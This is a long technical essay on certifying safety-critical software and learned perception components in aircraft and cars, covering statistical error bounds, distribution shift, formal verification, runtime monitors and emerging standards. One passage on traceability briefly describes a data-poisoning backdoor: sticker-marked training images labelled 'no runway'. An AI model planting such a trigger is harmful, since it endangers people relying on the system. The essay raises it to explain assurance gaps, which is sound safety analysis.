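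This example is easier to analyze in hindsight. An analyst in the 1980s could have filled in the "too late" row and still judged that the delay would never exceed a second. STPA gives no probabilities, so it cannot determine how much delay to accept, or how to balance the risk of a late command against that of a dangerous one in flight. With MCAS, the hazard list already included the relevant hazard. STPA might have helped at the next step, because analysts using it also treat pilots as controllers and consider what the pilots would see and believe if a sensor failed.

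### Harm without a malfunction

Carmakers have a separate standard for this kind of problem, ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which means safety from harm caused by a system that is working as built. ISO 26262, their adaptation of IEC 61508, deals with hazards from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction.

Suppose a car's emergency brake uses a camera, and low sun hides a pedestrian from it. The camera meets its data sheet and the program processes the image correctly, but the car does not stop. ISO 21448 calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. It may lie in the specification, if nobody specified what the car should do in low sun, or in performance, if the camera cannot detect pedestrians well enough in that light. The low sun is the triggering condition, the circumstance that turns the weakness into dangerous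 behaviour. The standard also covers misuse that developers can reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

Developers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. They reduce the known hazardous ones by changing the design or restricting where the system may operate. To find the unknown ones, they drive, simulate and search for unusual combinations, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They may argue this using a numerical target, such as a maximum rate of harmful events per hour of driving.

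Under ISO 21448, unlike the older framing, a system can be dangerous without any malfunction, and developers have to look for that danger in the world as well as in their own documents. Looking beyond the documents matters even more for components whose behaviour engineers specify only through data. The standard also makes frequency relevant again, because the operational profile includes how often the sun is low on a given road. But it supplements ISO 26262 and mainly addresses driver assistance and automated driving.

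### Whether the usual checks would have found the problem

Defenders of the older framing can argue that it already counts these accidents as systematic failures, because changing the spoiler conditions or making MCAS compare both sensors would remove the cause. On this view, even using a camera that low sun can blind is a design fault if its maker should have chosen a better one.

This classification is correct, and it is useful in practice because it rules out treating such accidents as bad luck. But it covers every wrong requirement, whether or not the prescribed work can find it, and most of that work cannot find wrong requirements.

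The structural coverage tests for Level A are an especially clear example of this. Suppose a reverser may deploy only when the left leg is compressed, the right leg is compressed and the pilot has selected reverse. To satisfy MC/DC, the testers need a case in which the left leg is not compressed but the other two conditions are met. The program passes this test if it keeps the reverser shut, which is what happened under the same conditions in the Warsaw landing. A test of the São Paulo condition would likewise confirm that the spoilers stay down when one lever is at climb.

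Statistical testing also misses unsafe requirements if the testers take the expected results from those requirements. They could run the Warsaw program on thousands of realistic landings, include one-legged touchdowns in their true proportion, and record no failures. To find the problem, they would have to judge each landing by whether the aeroplane stopped safely, which requires simulating the aeroplane and the runway as well as running the program.

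Other prescribed activities had a better chance of catching the unsafe requirements. Reviewers who validate system requirements check whether they are right, and an experienced pilot might have asked about landing on one leg. Boeing's simulator sessions were the right kind of test but needed a more realistic failure. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that a failure could produce, and that the FAA develop proper methods for checking assumptions about pilots. Before the São Paulo accident, experience in service had already revealed the danger, but nobody had required a change to the aeroplanes.

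### What formal analysis can add

Daniels and Tudor propose formal methods as part of the remedy. Engineers write the requirements in a language with exact meanings, and a tool checks whether they are consistent, so that no two conflict, and complete, so that they specify a response to every combination of inputs. This would catch a specification that omitted the case of one lever in reverse and the other at climb. The A320's requirements covered that case, but the response they specified was dangerous.

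A tool can also prove a property that engineers state separately, but the result depends on how they state it. For example, they might ask it to prove that the reversers are always available when the aeroplane is on the ground. If they define "on the ground" as both legs compressed, the proof succeeds trivially, because the definition repeats the requirement. If they define it as any main wheel touching the runway, the tool produces a counterexample in which the right wheel is down but the left leg is not yet compressed. To choose the second definition, engineers need knowledge of how aeroplanes land that the tool cannot supply.

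Daniels and Tudor report a 2018 trial at Warwick University's manufacturing group that compared ways of finding such errors. The organisers planted 48 errors in real automotive requirements and designs. Three people searched for them separately, one by ordinary review, one with a commercial verification tool and one with a formal tool called Modelworks, and all three found all 48. Modelworks was much faster, cutting the work in one case from 52 hours to 10, and it found a 49th error that nobody had planted. Tudor's company, D-RisQ, makes Modelworks, so an independent repeat would be useful. The trial is good evidence about errors that people recognise once they see them, because the organisers could plant only mistakes they already knew about. It is weaker evidence about errors like the requirement for weight on both legs, which the engineers believed correctly described a landing.

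## Learned components: repeatable behaviour without a full specification

The A320's requirement for weight on both landing-gear legs was unsafe, but engineers could read it, argue about it and change it. Nobody can write such a requirement for recognising a runway in a camera image, because it would have to specify the right answer for every possible image. Engineers instead train a network on examples.

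Once developers have frozen a network's parameters and fixed the order of its arithmetic, any failure to detect the runway in a stored image will recur every time that image is replayed. But nobody could have predicted that failure from any document.

People who write about certification often confuse repeatability with having a full specification. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) takes DO-178C to assume that the same input always produces the same output. It then argues that a trained network breaks this assumption because its behaviour does not follow directly from its requirements. That is true of the network's behaviour, but it shows a missing specification, not a lack of repeatability. The article also mentions random sampling, which a runway detector does not need. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) contrasts neural networks with "deterministic code" that engineers can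 check against defined requirements. A frozen network is also deterministic code, but it lacks those requirements. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* quotes a better wording from an earlier aviation study, that the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic".

### Where an error comes from

Suppose a runway detector misses a wet runway at dusk, when the low sun reflects off the water. An engineer looking for the cause would have to go through four stages of its development:

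1. **Data collection.** The team gathered 200,000 images, but only 200 showed a wet runway at dusk, because its pilots flew mostly in good weather.
2. **Labelling.** People marked the runway in each image by hand. In 30 of the 200, glare hid the edges and the labeller entered "no runway".
3. **Training objective.** The training procedure tries to minimise a penalty for mistakes, called the loss. It counted every mistake equally, so a network could get all 200 of these images wrong and still be right on 99.9% of the set.
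4. **Generalisation.** The network also has to give answers for images outside the training set, and no training image settled what it would do with this one.

The labelling mistake can also hide the problem from testers. If the same people labelled the test images, the test may count a missed runway as correct. Similarly, a checking tool with the same wrong sign as the valve program would accept the program's failures.

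*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by a working group from the aviation, railway and car industries, points out that the usual loss functions ignore safety. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian may kill someone, while braking for a pedestrian who isn't there is less dangerous, but these functions count both errors equally. Developers can penalise misses more heavily, but the network will then tend to raise more false alarms.

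The white paper also divides generalisation error into three sources. The network's structure may be unable to express the right function. The training images are only a sample, so even the function that fits them best may be wrong on other images. And the training procedure may stop before it finds that function.

More images taken at dusk, correct labels or a different penalty might each have prevented the miss, but it is also possible that none of them would have. An engineer can point to one wrong sign in the valve program. The program that runs the network consists of multiplications, additions and simple comparisons, all of them correct, and no single parameter represents wet runways.

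*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines how the car industry's safety standard would apply to machine learning. It says that the network's structure, the learning algorithm and the training set can all contain faults, but also that developers must assume a learned component will fail from time to time. A team can follow good practice at every stage and still produce a network that gets 1% of images wrong. The developers know before release that failures will occur, but not on which images. The older argument traces each software failure to somebody's mistake, but an investigator of one of these failures may find no mistake beyond the decision to use the component.

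### Correcting one error can create another

A very small detector shows why. It measures the edge sharpness and contrast of an image, multiplies each measurement by a parameter and adds the results. It reports a runway if the total is above 1. Both parameters start at 1. To correct the missed runway, retraining raises the parameter for edge sharpness to 1.2.

| Image | Edge sharpness | Contrast | Total before | Total after |
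|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet runway at dusk | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90, missed | 1.06, detected |
| Straight road | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.90, correctly rejected | 1.05, mistaken for a runway |

Both images depend on the same parameter, so the change that corrects one answer makes the other wrong. Real networks have thousands or millions of parameters, and many of them affect the answer for almost every image, so retraining can change a network's output for any image. Correcting the valve program's comparison sign changes its output only at 150 °C, which an engineer can confirm by reading the code.

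The average can hide this. Suppose a network gets 1,000 of 100,000 test images wrong before retraining and 900 wrong afterwards. It may have corrected 400 errors and introduced 300 new ones. The new network is better overall but worse for a pilot approaching one of the 300 runways that only the old one would have detected.

Salay and colleagues add that training can produce a different network even from the same data, and that a slight change to the training set can arbitrarily rearrange the network's internal structure. This makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, conclude that the whole system needs validating again after any retraining because a change is hard to trace through the network. They do not measure how often retraining causes new errors. A team can measure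 this for its own network by running the old and new versions on the same images, but only for images it already has.

### What the development objectives still show

The edition of ISO 26262 that Salay and colleagues examined lists 75 techniques for software development, 34 of which apply to individual units of code. They found that about 40% of the 34 do not apply to a learned component at all. One is a rule against using the same variable name for different things. The percentage counts every technique equally, so it does not measure how much assurance is lost, which depends on what can still be established under each main objective.

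A team can still write complete requirements at the highest level, such as "detect the runway from 3 km", and link them to hazards. It can also specify the data, such as a minimum number of images for each kind of weather. The gap is in the requirements between these two levels. Salay and colleagues discuss the view that perception may be "inherently unspecifiable", because people recognise categories such as "pedestrian" from examples as well as rules. Engineers can still write partial requirements. For example, if no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall, an ordinary program can reject any taller detection. Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard could require engineers to program a function conventionally if they can specify it fully.

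*Traceability* still connects hazards to data requirements, and a file of parameters to the images and settings that produced it, but it does not connect a requirement to the parameters that implement it. Tracing parameters back to requirements is even harder. A reviewer who finds lines of code that no requirement explains can ask for their removal, but an unwanted response in a network is spread over parameters that also produce wanted responses. An attacker could exploit this by adding images with a certain sticker to the training data, all labelled "no runway". The network would then contain a hidden function, like the flight simulator in Excel, but with no separate code to find.

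Testers can run *requirements-based tests* on a network because these tests don't require knowing how it works inside. Salay and colleagues class one useful kind, tests at the edges of a range, as directly applicable, while Morikawa and Matsubara write that they cannot be applied. Whether they apply depends on the input. A network that takes speeds and distances has ranges with edges, like the valve's temperature. An image has no equivalent of 150 °C, because nobody can say at which shade of grey a runway stops being visible.

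An engineer also learns less from a passed test of a network. If the valve program opens the valve at 151, the engineer can see from its code that 152 follows the same path. A network's correct answer on one image is evidence about that image and, combined with many other results, about the error rate, but it does not show that the network would also be correct on a slightly darker image.

*Structural coverage* loses most of its meaning for a neural network. In a common design, each unit, or neuron, adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The program repeats the same few lines for every neuron. Almost any image produces some positive and some negative totals, so one image can execute every statement and both outcomes of the decision about whether the total is negative. That decision has a single condition, so this is also full MC/DC. The same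 image would achieve the same coverage on an untrained network with random parameters. Coverage still shows that the program running the network contains no untested code.

Counting the neurons that tests activate, instead of the lines of code they execute, does not help much. If a network has 10,000 neurons, each active on half of all images independently of the others, twenty random images have about a 99% chance of activating every neuron at least once. If each neuron were active on only one image in ten, about 130 images would be enough. But the network's answer for an image depends on which neurons are active together, and 10,000 neurons allow more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ combinations. A low count can indicate that the test images are too much alike, but a full count is weak evidence that the tests are adequate.

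In a *review*, people can read the training program, the labelling instructions and the labels. A second person who labels the same images independently may catch mistakes, as a second tester does with ordinary software. Nobody can read through the parameters in the same way. Morikawa and Matsubara assessed four techniques for explaining learned components, including LIME, which indicates what led to a particular output. They judged that some could partly support specification, consistency checks or white-box testing, but none could fully support any of them.

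### A million test images

Since tests of a network produce an error rate, an assessor needs to know how far the true rate might exceed the measured one. Suppose testers draw n images at random from the operational profile and keep them out of training. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by ε or more to e^(−2nε²). For 99% confidence, the testers set this equal to 0.01. With a million images, the result is

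ε = √(ln 100 / 2n) = √(4.605 / 2,000,000) ≈ 0.0015.

If the network got 1% of the images wrong, the testers can claim that its true error rate is below 1.15%. They don't need to know anything about its structure, only that nobody changed it in response to the test. The inequality gives a loose limit when errors are very rare. If a network made no mistakes on the million images, the inequality would give a limit of 0.15%, while the formula for failure-free testing would give about 0.00046%.

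The images must also be independent, but frames from the same video are not. Suppose the million images come from 200 independent landings, each filmed for 5,000 frames. If the frames within each landing are nearly alike, the safe choice is to set n to 200, which raises the limit from 0.0015 to about 0.11. Doubling the frame rate would double the number of images without changing the limit.

Testers can use the same images to choose among several networks if they adjust the limit to account for the choice. With 20 candidates, the limit rises only to 0.0019. Training also chooses among candidates, but among so many that limits based on the training images alone are far looser. In an example from Delseny and colleagues, the measure of the network's complexity is 100,000, and developers who want the error on the training images to be within 0.00001 of the true error would need about 10¹⁵ training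 samples. Delseny and colleagues call this approach theoretically correct but practically intractable, though they note that researchers have proved tighter limits in some cases.

A detector's failure rate per hour depends on how often obstacles appear as well as on its error rate per image. In the white paper's example, a detector fails on one obstacle in a thousand. That gives 0.06 failures an hour in a city with one obstacle a minute, and 0.001 in the countryside with one obstacle an hour. Both rates are many orders of magnitude above aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours, so no detector of this quality could be the only protection against a catastrophic hazard.

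### Ten misses in a row

A camera supplies many images a second, so a developer might expect a later frame to make up for a miss. If a detector misses 1% of frames, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that it misses ten particular frames in a row is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰.

At 30 frames a second, ten frames last a third of a second. The runway, the light and the water on the ground hardly change in that time, and a repeatable function given almost the same image tends to return the same answer. Suppose half of the detector's misses come from approaches on which it misses every frame. These make up 0.5% of approaches, so the chance of ten misses in a row is at least 0.005, and the calculation that assumed independent misses would be too low by a factor of at least 5 × 10¹⁷.

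Separately written programs also failed together because some inputs were harder than others. The effect is stronger here because the same program handles every frame. Extra frames do help when the network's score is close to its threshold, because small changes in the image may push the score over. A team can measure how much they help by keeping its test images in sequence and counting how many misses come in long runs.

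A second network may share the first one's weaknesses. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest using three or more networks with different designs, training data and development teams. They think it is possible to treat a joint failure as a safe fault if the networks work independently. Delseny and colleagues consider this independence difficult to demonstrate. Adding a different kind of sensor gives better reason to expect that the sensors will miss different things, but somebody then has to decide what the system should do when they disagree.

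### A stopped car in Philadelphia

On 3 March 2024, shortly after 3 a.m., a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stopped Hyundai on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at about 72 miles an hour. The impact pushed the Hyundai into a second stopped car, and the drivers of both died. The Ford was steering and controlling its speed in a hands-free mode called BlueCruise, which requires the driver to keep watching the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs the last two seconds from the car's recorded data:

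1. At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, the car was tracking a moving vehicle, probably one that had just swerved round the stopped cars.
2. At 0.4 seconds, the system that combines radar and camera data registered a stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead.
3. In the last 0.2 seconds, the system requested a collision warning. Nobody knows whether the driver received it.
4. The system never requested emergency braking.

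The camera system did not detect a threat. According to the NTSB, the late detection most likely came from the radar, and a radar signal alone may not have been enough to trigger braking. False alarms are a greater concern for emergency braking than for a warning. By the time of the detection, braking could have done little, because a car at this speed needs about 200 feet to stop even under hard braking.

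Carmakers commonly use neural networks to recognise vehicles in camera images. The NTSB based its explanation on what each sensor system reported, not on how Ford built the detector. To trace the miss back to data, labels or training, engineers would need the images the detector received. The investigators had low-resolution images taken once a second, too few to replay the failure frame by frame.

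The NTSB gave the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause. She was impaired by alcohol and probably distracted by her phone, and she relied too much on the automation. The investigators also judged that the collision-avoidance systems likely could not handle the combination of a stationary car, motorway speed and darkness. Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, reported that a Ford spokesperson told CNN they had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". On Ford's account, the car drove into another at full speed although nothing was broken. ISO 21448 would call such a limitation a functional insufficiency.

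Eight days earlier, another Mach-E in the same mode had hit a stationary Honda in San Antonio, killing its driver. The road was lit, and the line of sight was 1,300 feet. The system again did not request braking. That car recorded less data, so nobody can show that the detector failed in the same way. Still, a weakness that recurs under similar conditions explains two such crashes better than a chance malfunction does.

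### When the operating conditions change

A measured error rate applies to the mixture of conditions in the test. Engineers call a difference between the conditions in training or testing and those in service a *distribution shift*. Suppose a runway detector gets 0.2% of images wrong on dry days and 20% wrong on wet runways at dusk:

| Where the images come from | Share that are wet and at dusk | Overall error rate |
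|---|---|---|
| The test set | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| A northern airport in winter | 10% | 2.2% |

Both rows describe the same network. With a million test images, the inequality would have bounded the true error rate at about 0.45%, and the winter rate is nearly five times that. The inequality still holds, because it applies only to images drawn in the same way as the test images.

The valve program also had different failure rates at plants A and B, but an engineer who knew its failure region could recalculate the rate from a new temperature log. Nobody can list a runway detector's failure region, so its developers can recalculate its error rate only for conditions they thought to measure separately. If wildfire smoke never appeared in the test set, they have no error rate for smoke.

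Monitors can try to recognise unfamiliar conditions. Some compare incoming images with the training data, and others look for unusual patterns of active neurons. In 2021 Delseny and colleagues described both methods as research topics and said that nobody could guarantee their reliability.

A US investigation shows what can happen when a similar monitor misses a change. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, has been examining Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras. The system includes software to detect when conditions such as glare impair the cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, this software did not detect the impairment or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency had identified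 nine incidents, one of them fatal. In further crashes that it found in Tesla's responses, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla's analysis suggested that a later update might have affected three of the nine incidents. NHTSA has raised a concern but has not found a defect. Its summary does not establish whether the training data lacked such scenes or the cameras could not record the vehicle clearly. The agency moved the case to a more detailed stage in March 2026 and asked Tesla for more data in July in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

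### What a proof can cover

Formal verification can sometimes replace sampling with proof. An engineer states a condition on a network's inputs and a condition on its outputs. A tool then tries to prove that every input meeting the first condition gives an output meeting the second, or to find a counterexample.

For example, a tiny network might have one input, x, between 0 and 1. One neuron outputs x, a second outputs 1 − x, and the network adds the two. An engineer wants to prove that the sum is always below 1.6.

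1. The tool works out that each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. This does not prove the property. The true sum is always 1, but the tool has ignored that both neurons depend on the same x.
2. It splits the inputs in half. For x between 0 and 0.5, the first neuron gives at most 0.5 and the second at most 1, so the sum is at most 1.5.
3. For x between 0.5 and 1, the sum is again at most 1.5. The property therefore holds for every x, although the tool has not run the network on any of them.

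Researchers compare such tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports eleven. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, also calculates limits and splits the problem, but its formulas track how neurons depend on each other. Repeated splitting can multiply the work until time runs out. The organisers allow six hours for each set of related problems, which is an average of 3.6 minutes per problem in a set of 100.

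The networks in the competition vary greatly in size. The ACAS Xu networks, which are experimental and give advice on avoiding collisions between aircraft, are among the smallest. Each takes five numbers, such as distance and speed, and has 300 neurons in its inner layers. Engineers can ask broad questions about them, such as how the network responds whenever another aircraft is far away and much slower. VGG-16, an image classifier at the other extreme, has about 138 million parameters. Questions about image classifiers are usually much narrower, such as whether the answer stays the same when the pixels of one given image change slightly.

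This property is called local robustness, and it is different from correctness. If a network misses the wet runway, a tool may prove that it also misses every slightly altered copy of the image. The engineer cannot extend the check to every image of a runway, because that would require the specification nobody can write. Rain and glare also change an image far more than the small alterations these proofs cover.

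The proofs have practical limits too. Many tools analyse the network as if it used exact arithmetic, but it runs with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that for inputs very close to a threshold, the verdict can depend on how a computer does the calculation. The tools can also contain faults. In the competition, an entrant loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one. Ladner and colleagues write that the verification of neural networks "remains an open problem".

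Engineers can do much better when they have a complete reference. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) considers networks that reproduce large lookup tables of decisions. Engineers run the network on every entry and store each case where its output differs from the table. The paper presents this as a deterministic replacement for a statistical argument, because every entry is tested. Five inputs of 40 values each would give about 102 million cases, which a computer taking 10 microseconds per case could check in 17 minutes. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible values, far too many to check. The method also assumes the table is correct, so it would preserve any unsafe decision in it.

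### Random errors or faults in the data

Delseny and colleagues argue that learned components need probabilistic assurance. They call learning "fundamentally stochastic" and say it produces random errors, which software standards do not address. They conclude that existing standards do not apply to such software in their current form, and that its specification should include an acceptable error rate, as hardware specifications do. *Bounding the Black Box* also proposes a statistical form of certification.

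The conclusion is stronger than the reason given for it. The white paper defines a systematic error as one that recurs whenever somebody repeats a measurement in the same way. By that definition, a frozen network's error on a stored image is systematic. Chance affects data collection, training and the inputs the network later receives. But the inputs to ordinary software also depend on chance, and that alone is enough to give it a failure probability.

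Salay and colleagues stay closer to the older framing. They accept that learned components have their own kinds of faults, but point out that the resulting failure is the usual one, an incorrect output for some input, so existing failure analysis still applies. They would extend the process by requiring specifications for training data, measures of how well the data cover the expected conditions, and tools for finding bad examples. The standard would also state the purpose of each technique, so that developers of a network could achieve that purpose by other means. The clear practical advantage of this approach is that it directs effort to the stages at which people can correct something.

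An extended process cannot replace an error rate. Engineers can argue that careful work has probably left no serious fault in Level A code, and they can put a probability on that belief. But nobody could honestly state a 90% probability that a runway detector will never miss a runway. As Morikawa and Matsubara observe, its output can be wrong even if the whole development followed a reliable process.

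The white paper compares error rates with acceptable risk, which offers a way to decide how much each kind of evidence matters. If the network's error rate is far below the acceptable risk, ordinary engineering faults matter more and the existing standards are enough. If the two are similar, developers have to control both engineering faults and the network's errors. If the error rate is far above the acceptable risk, a more rigorous process will not lower it enough, and something outside the network has to catch its errors. A detector that misses 1% of runways belongs in the last group if a miss could be catastrophic. Salay and colleagues take a similar view of the most demanding car functions, doubting that better training data alone could ever reduce the error rate enough.

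Morikawa and Matsubara describe the usual remedy, an independent monitor that stops the learned component or substitutes a safe output. Developers can build the monitor to the required safety level and treat the network as unrelated to safety. This works only if the monitor can detect danger without the network. An aeroplane can compare a reported runway with its satellite-navigation position and a map of airports, but a car has no map of where pedestrians are about to step into the road.

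## How certification is being adapted to learned components

The old argument about software still covers a conventional monitor placed around a network, but not the network itself. Regulators and standards committees are still working out how much more of that argument they can keep. They have added controls on how a network may change, requirements for its data, limits on where it operates, and evidence from service. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American report on research done between 2021 and 2024, still reports uncertainty about how to certify such systems "confidently".

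### Freezing the model and planning its changes

The simplest precaution is to lock the algorithm. In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defined a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. These properties are separate, since a frozen language model that picks its words at random has the second but not the first. A program that keeps learning could still be repeatable if engineers counted everything it had learned as part of its state.

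Locking a network preserves the claims that every copy is identical and that the same input gives the same output. A locked network does not wear out, but a change in operating conditions can reduce its performance as wear would. If a hospital replaces its scanners, the network may then miss more tumours, though nothing in the software has changed.

A strict lock would also require a new application for every improvement. Congress dealt with this in December 2022 by letting the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. Under guidance the agency finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, their risks and benefits, and how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can release any update that stays within it without applying again.

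A plan that compares each new version only with the previous one can let small losses accumulate. Suppose a program finds 95% of bleeds on brain scans, and its plan allows each retrained version to find up to one percentage point fewer than the version it replaces. After ten updates, the program could find only 85% without breaking the plan. Comparing each update with the original version would prevent this. The test scans also need protection from repeated use, because a team that judges every update on the same thousand scans will gradually select networks that happen to suit those scans.

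Conventional approval applies to one fixed program. With a change plan, the FDA approves a procedure for producing later versions that nobody has seen yet. All copies in use on a given day may still be identical, but the approval is no longer tied to the program's exact contents.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Makers of most machines may assess their own. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Whether "self-evolving" covers a network that learned in the factory and has been frozen since can be disputed. Manufacturers have a financial incentive to read the phrase narrowly, because doing so avoids the outside assessment.

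Aviation has so far kept to frozen networks, which finish learning before the system enters service. Delseny and colleagues limited their white paper to these networks, calling this a reasonable and pragmatic choice for certification. The committees that write aviation standards made the same choice.

### Requirements for data and training

Freezing a network makes its errors repeatable but does not reduce their number. To reduce them, EASA has developed what it calls AI assurance. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists familiar activities, such as requirements definition, verification and version control, and adds controls on how developers collect, select and label data. It adds these because a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process".

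Developers begin with the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is allowed to operate. For a runway detector, these might be approaches by day or at dusk, at a normal angle, with at least 5 km of visibility. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that this domain defines where the network has to work as expected and gives developers a framework for choosing and preparing their data. A reviewer can then find a missing condition by comparing the document that defines the domain with the one that describes the data. The rare wet runways at dusk from the earlier example would appear as a nearly empty row in a table.

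Filling the table takes a lot of data. A domain with three kinds of light, two states of the runway surface, four kinds of weather and five kinds of runway marking has 120 combinations. The failure-free formula requires 299 approaches per combination, or 35,880 in all, to show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one approach in 100 in each. These have to be separate approaches, not frames from the same landing. One more condition with four values would raise the total to 143,520. Developers therefore have to argue that some combinations don't matter, and the strength of that argument depends on how well they understand what makes the network fail.

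EASA has not yet turned this approach into binding rules, but it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. On its consultation page, EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications written in response to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. The proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them, and EASA intends to adapt those standards to particular areas of aviation in a second proposal. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, gave 2026 as the date for the second proposal, but it had not appeared by September.

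The agency's guidance covers more than its proposed rules. On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of the third issue of its AI concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts. It also extends the guidance to "advanced automation", where the person responsible may be somewhere else or absent altogether. Applicants can use the paper to prepare for discussions with EASA, but it is not yet law.

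Makers of other products have more time. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), its duties for AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed these duties partly because the technical standards that companies would need in order to comply were late.

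### A network that is "correct" and still makes mistakes

Aviation companies are waiting for a standard that EUROCAE, which develops aviation standards in Europe, is writing with its American partner, SAE International. It has a name from each body, ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls it the first international standard for certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. The joint committee has been working since 2019 and released a draft for open comment in the summer of 2025, which EASA's proposal cites. The target publication date slipped from June 2026 to the third quarter of that year.

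*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides that the SAE International and EUROCAE committee presented to the FAA, describes the seventh draft of the standard. SAE's first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, so details may have changed since. The first issue was to cover only networks that are trained on labelled examples and do not adapt afterwards. It was also to cover only software no more critical than Level C, the level for software whose failure could have a "major" effect. A later issue would add other techniques, including reinforcement learning.

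The draft's central idea is the "machine learning constituent", which is one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run, treated as a single item. Conventional methods apply to everything outside it, so engineers still carry out a functional hazard assessment and use random failure rates for chips and sensors. New objectives cover the data, the training and the conversion of the trained model into the version that runs on the aircraft.

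One of the committee's slides describes a deployed model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, which applies the old all-or-nothing judgement to a network. A few lines later, the slide abandons this deterministic view by equating safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Both statements can hold only if "correct" has changed its meaning. The valve program was correct only if it gave the right output for every reading, but the network's correctness depends on its average performance. If the network is required to detect at least 99% of runways and detects 99.2%, it counts as correct even though it will miss eight in every thousand.

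This change is sensible, but it affects the safety calculation. Applicants leave a conventional program out of the fault tree because nobody knows its failure rate. The network's error rate is known, at least approximately, and omitting it would discard the most important number in the analysis. The problem remains even at Level C. If the detector misses 1% of runways and the aeroplane makes one approach every two hours, the detector fails 0.005 times per hour. The limit for a major failure condition is about 10⁻⁵ per hour, 500 times lower, so something else in the aeroplane has to make up the difference.

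The cap at Level C also protects airline passengers better than people in light aircraft, because the required level depends on the type of aircraft as well as the effect of a failure. EUROCAE notes that for many light aircraft, a failure that could kill everyone on board may call for only Level C software, where an airliner would need Level A. A network under the cap could therefore perform a function in a light aircraft that it could not perform alone in an airliner. This is arguably acceptable, since fewer people are at risk and the network may be better than the equipment it replaces, but the cap does not by itself keep learned components out of functions whose failure could kill people.

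The committee has described AI systems inconsistently. *WG-114*, EUROCAE's web page for its half of the committee, describes them as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other aircraft software. The slides are more accurate for a frozen network with fixed arithmetic. The draft compensates for the missing specification by putting requirements on the data.

The car industry already has a document of this kind, ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024. A publicly available specification (PAS) is a step short of a full standard, and committees use one when an industry wants guidance quickly. Developers use ISO/PAS 8800 alongside ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. They treat a data set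 much like a piece of software, with its own requirements, design, verification and maintenance, and then write an argument that the remaining errors are acceptable. This approach largely keeps the old belief that careful development produces safety, and extends it from code to data. But developers no longer claim that every failure results from somebody's mistake, and they accept that a well-made network will still sometimes be wrong.

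### A landing with a monitor and a backup

If a network's error rate is too high for the hazard, designers can add a runtime monitor, a conventional program that checks the network as it runs and can hand control to a backup.

In an invented example, a network uses camera images during an approach to estimate how far the aeroplane is to the left or right of the runway's centreline. The autopilot steers by this estimate. A monitor, which is an ordinary program, uses a satellite-navigation position and a stored map of runways to calculate the same distance. If the two results differ by more than a set amount for half a second, the monitor disconnects the network, and a conventional autopilot mode stops the descent and makes the aeroplane climb away.

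The designers first have to choose how far the network's estimate may differ from the satellite position. Suppose an error of 20 m would be dangerous, the network is normally within 4 m of the truth, and the satellite position is within 5 m. When everything is working, the two estimates can differ by up to 4 + 5 = 9 m. When the network is wrong by 20 m, they differ by at least 20 − 5 = 15 m. Any limit between 9 and 15 m will catch the dangerous errors without flagging the harmless ones, so the designers might choose 12 m.

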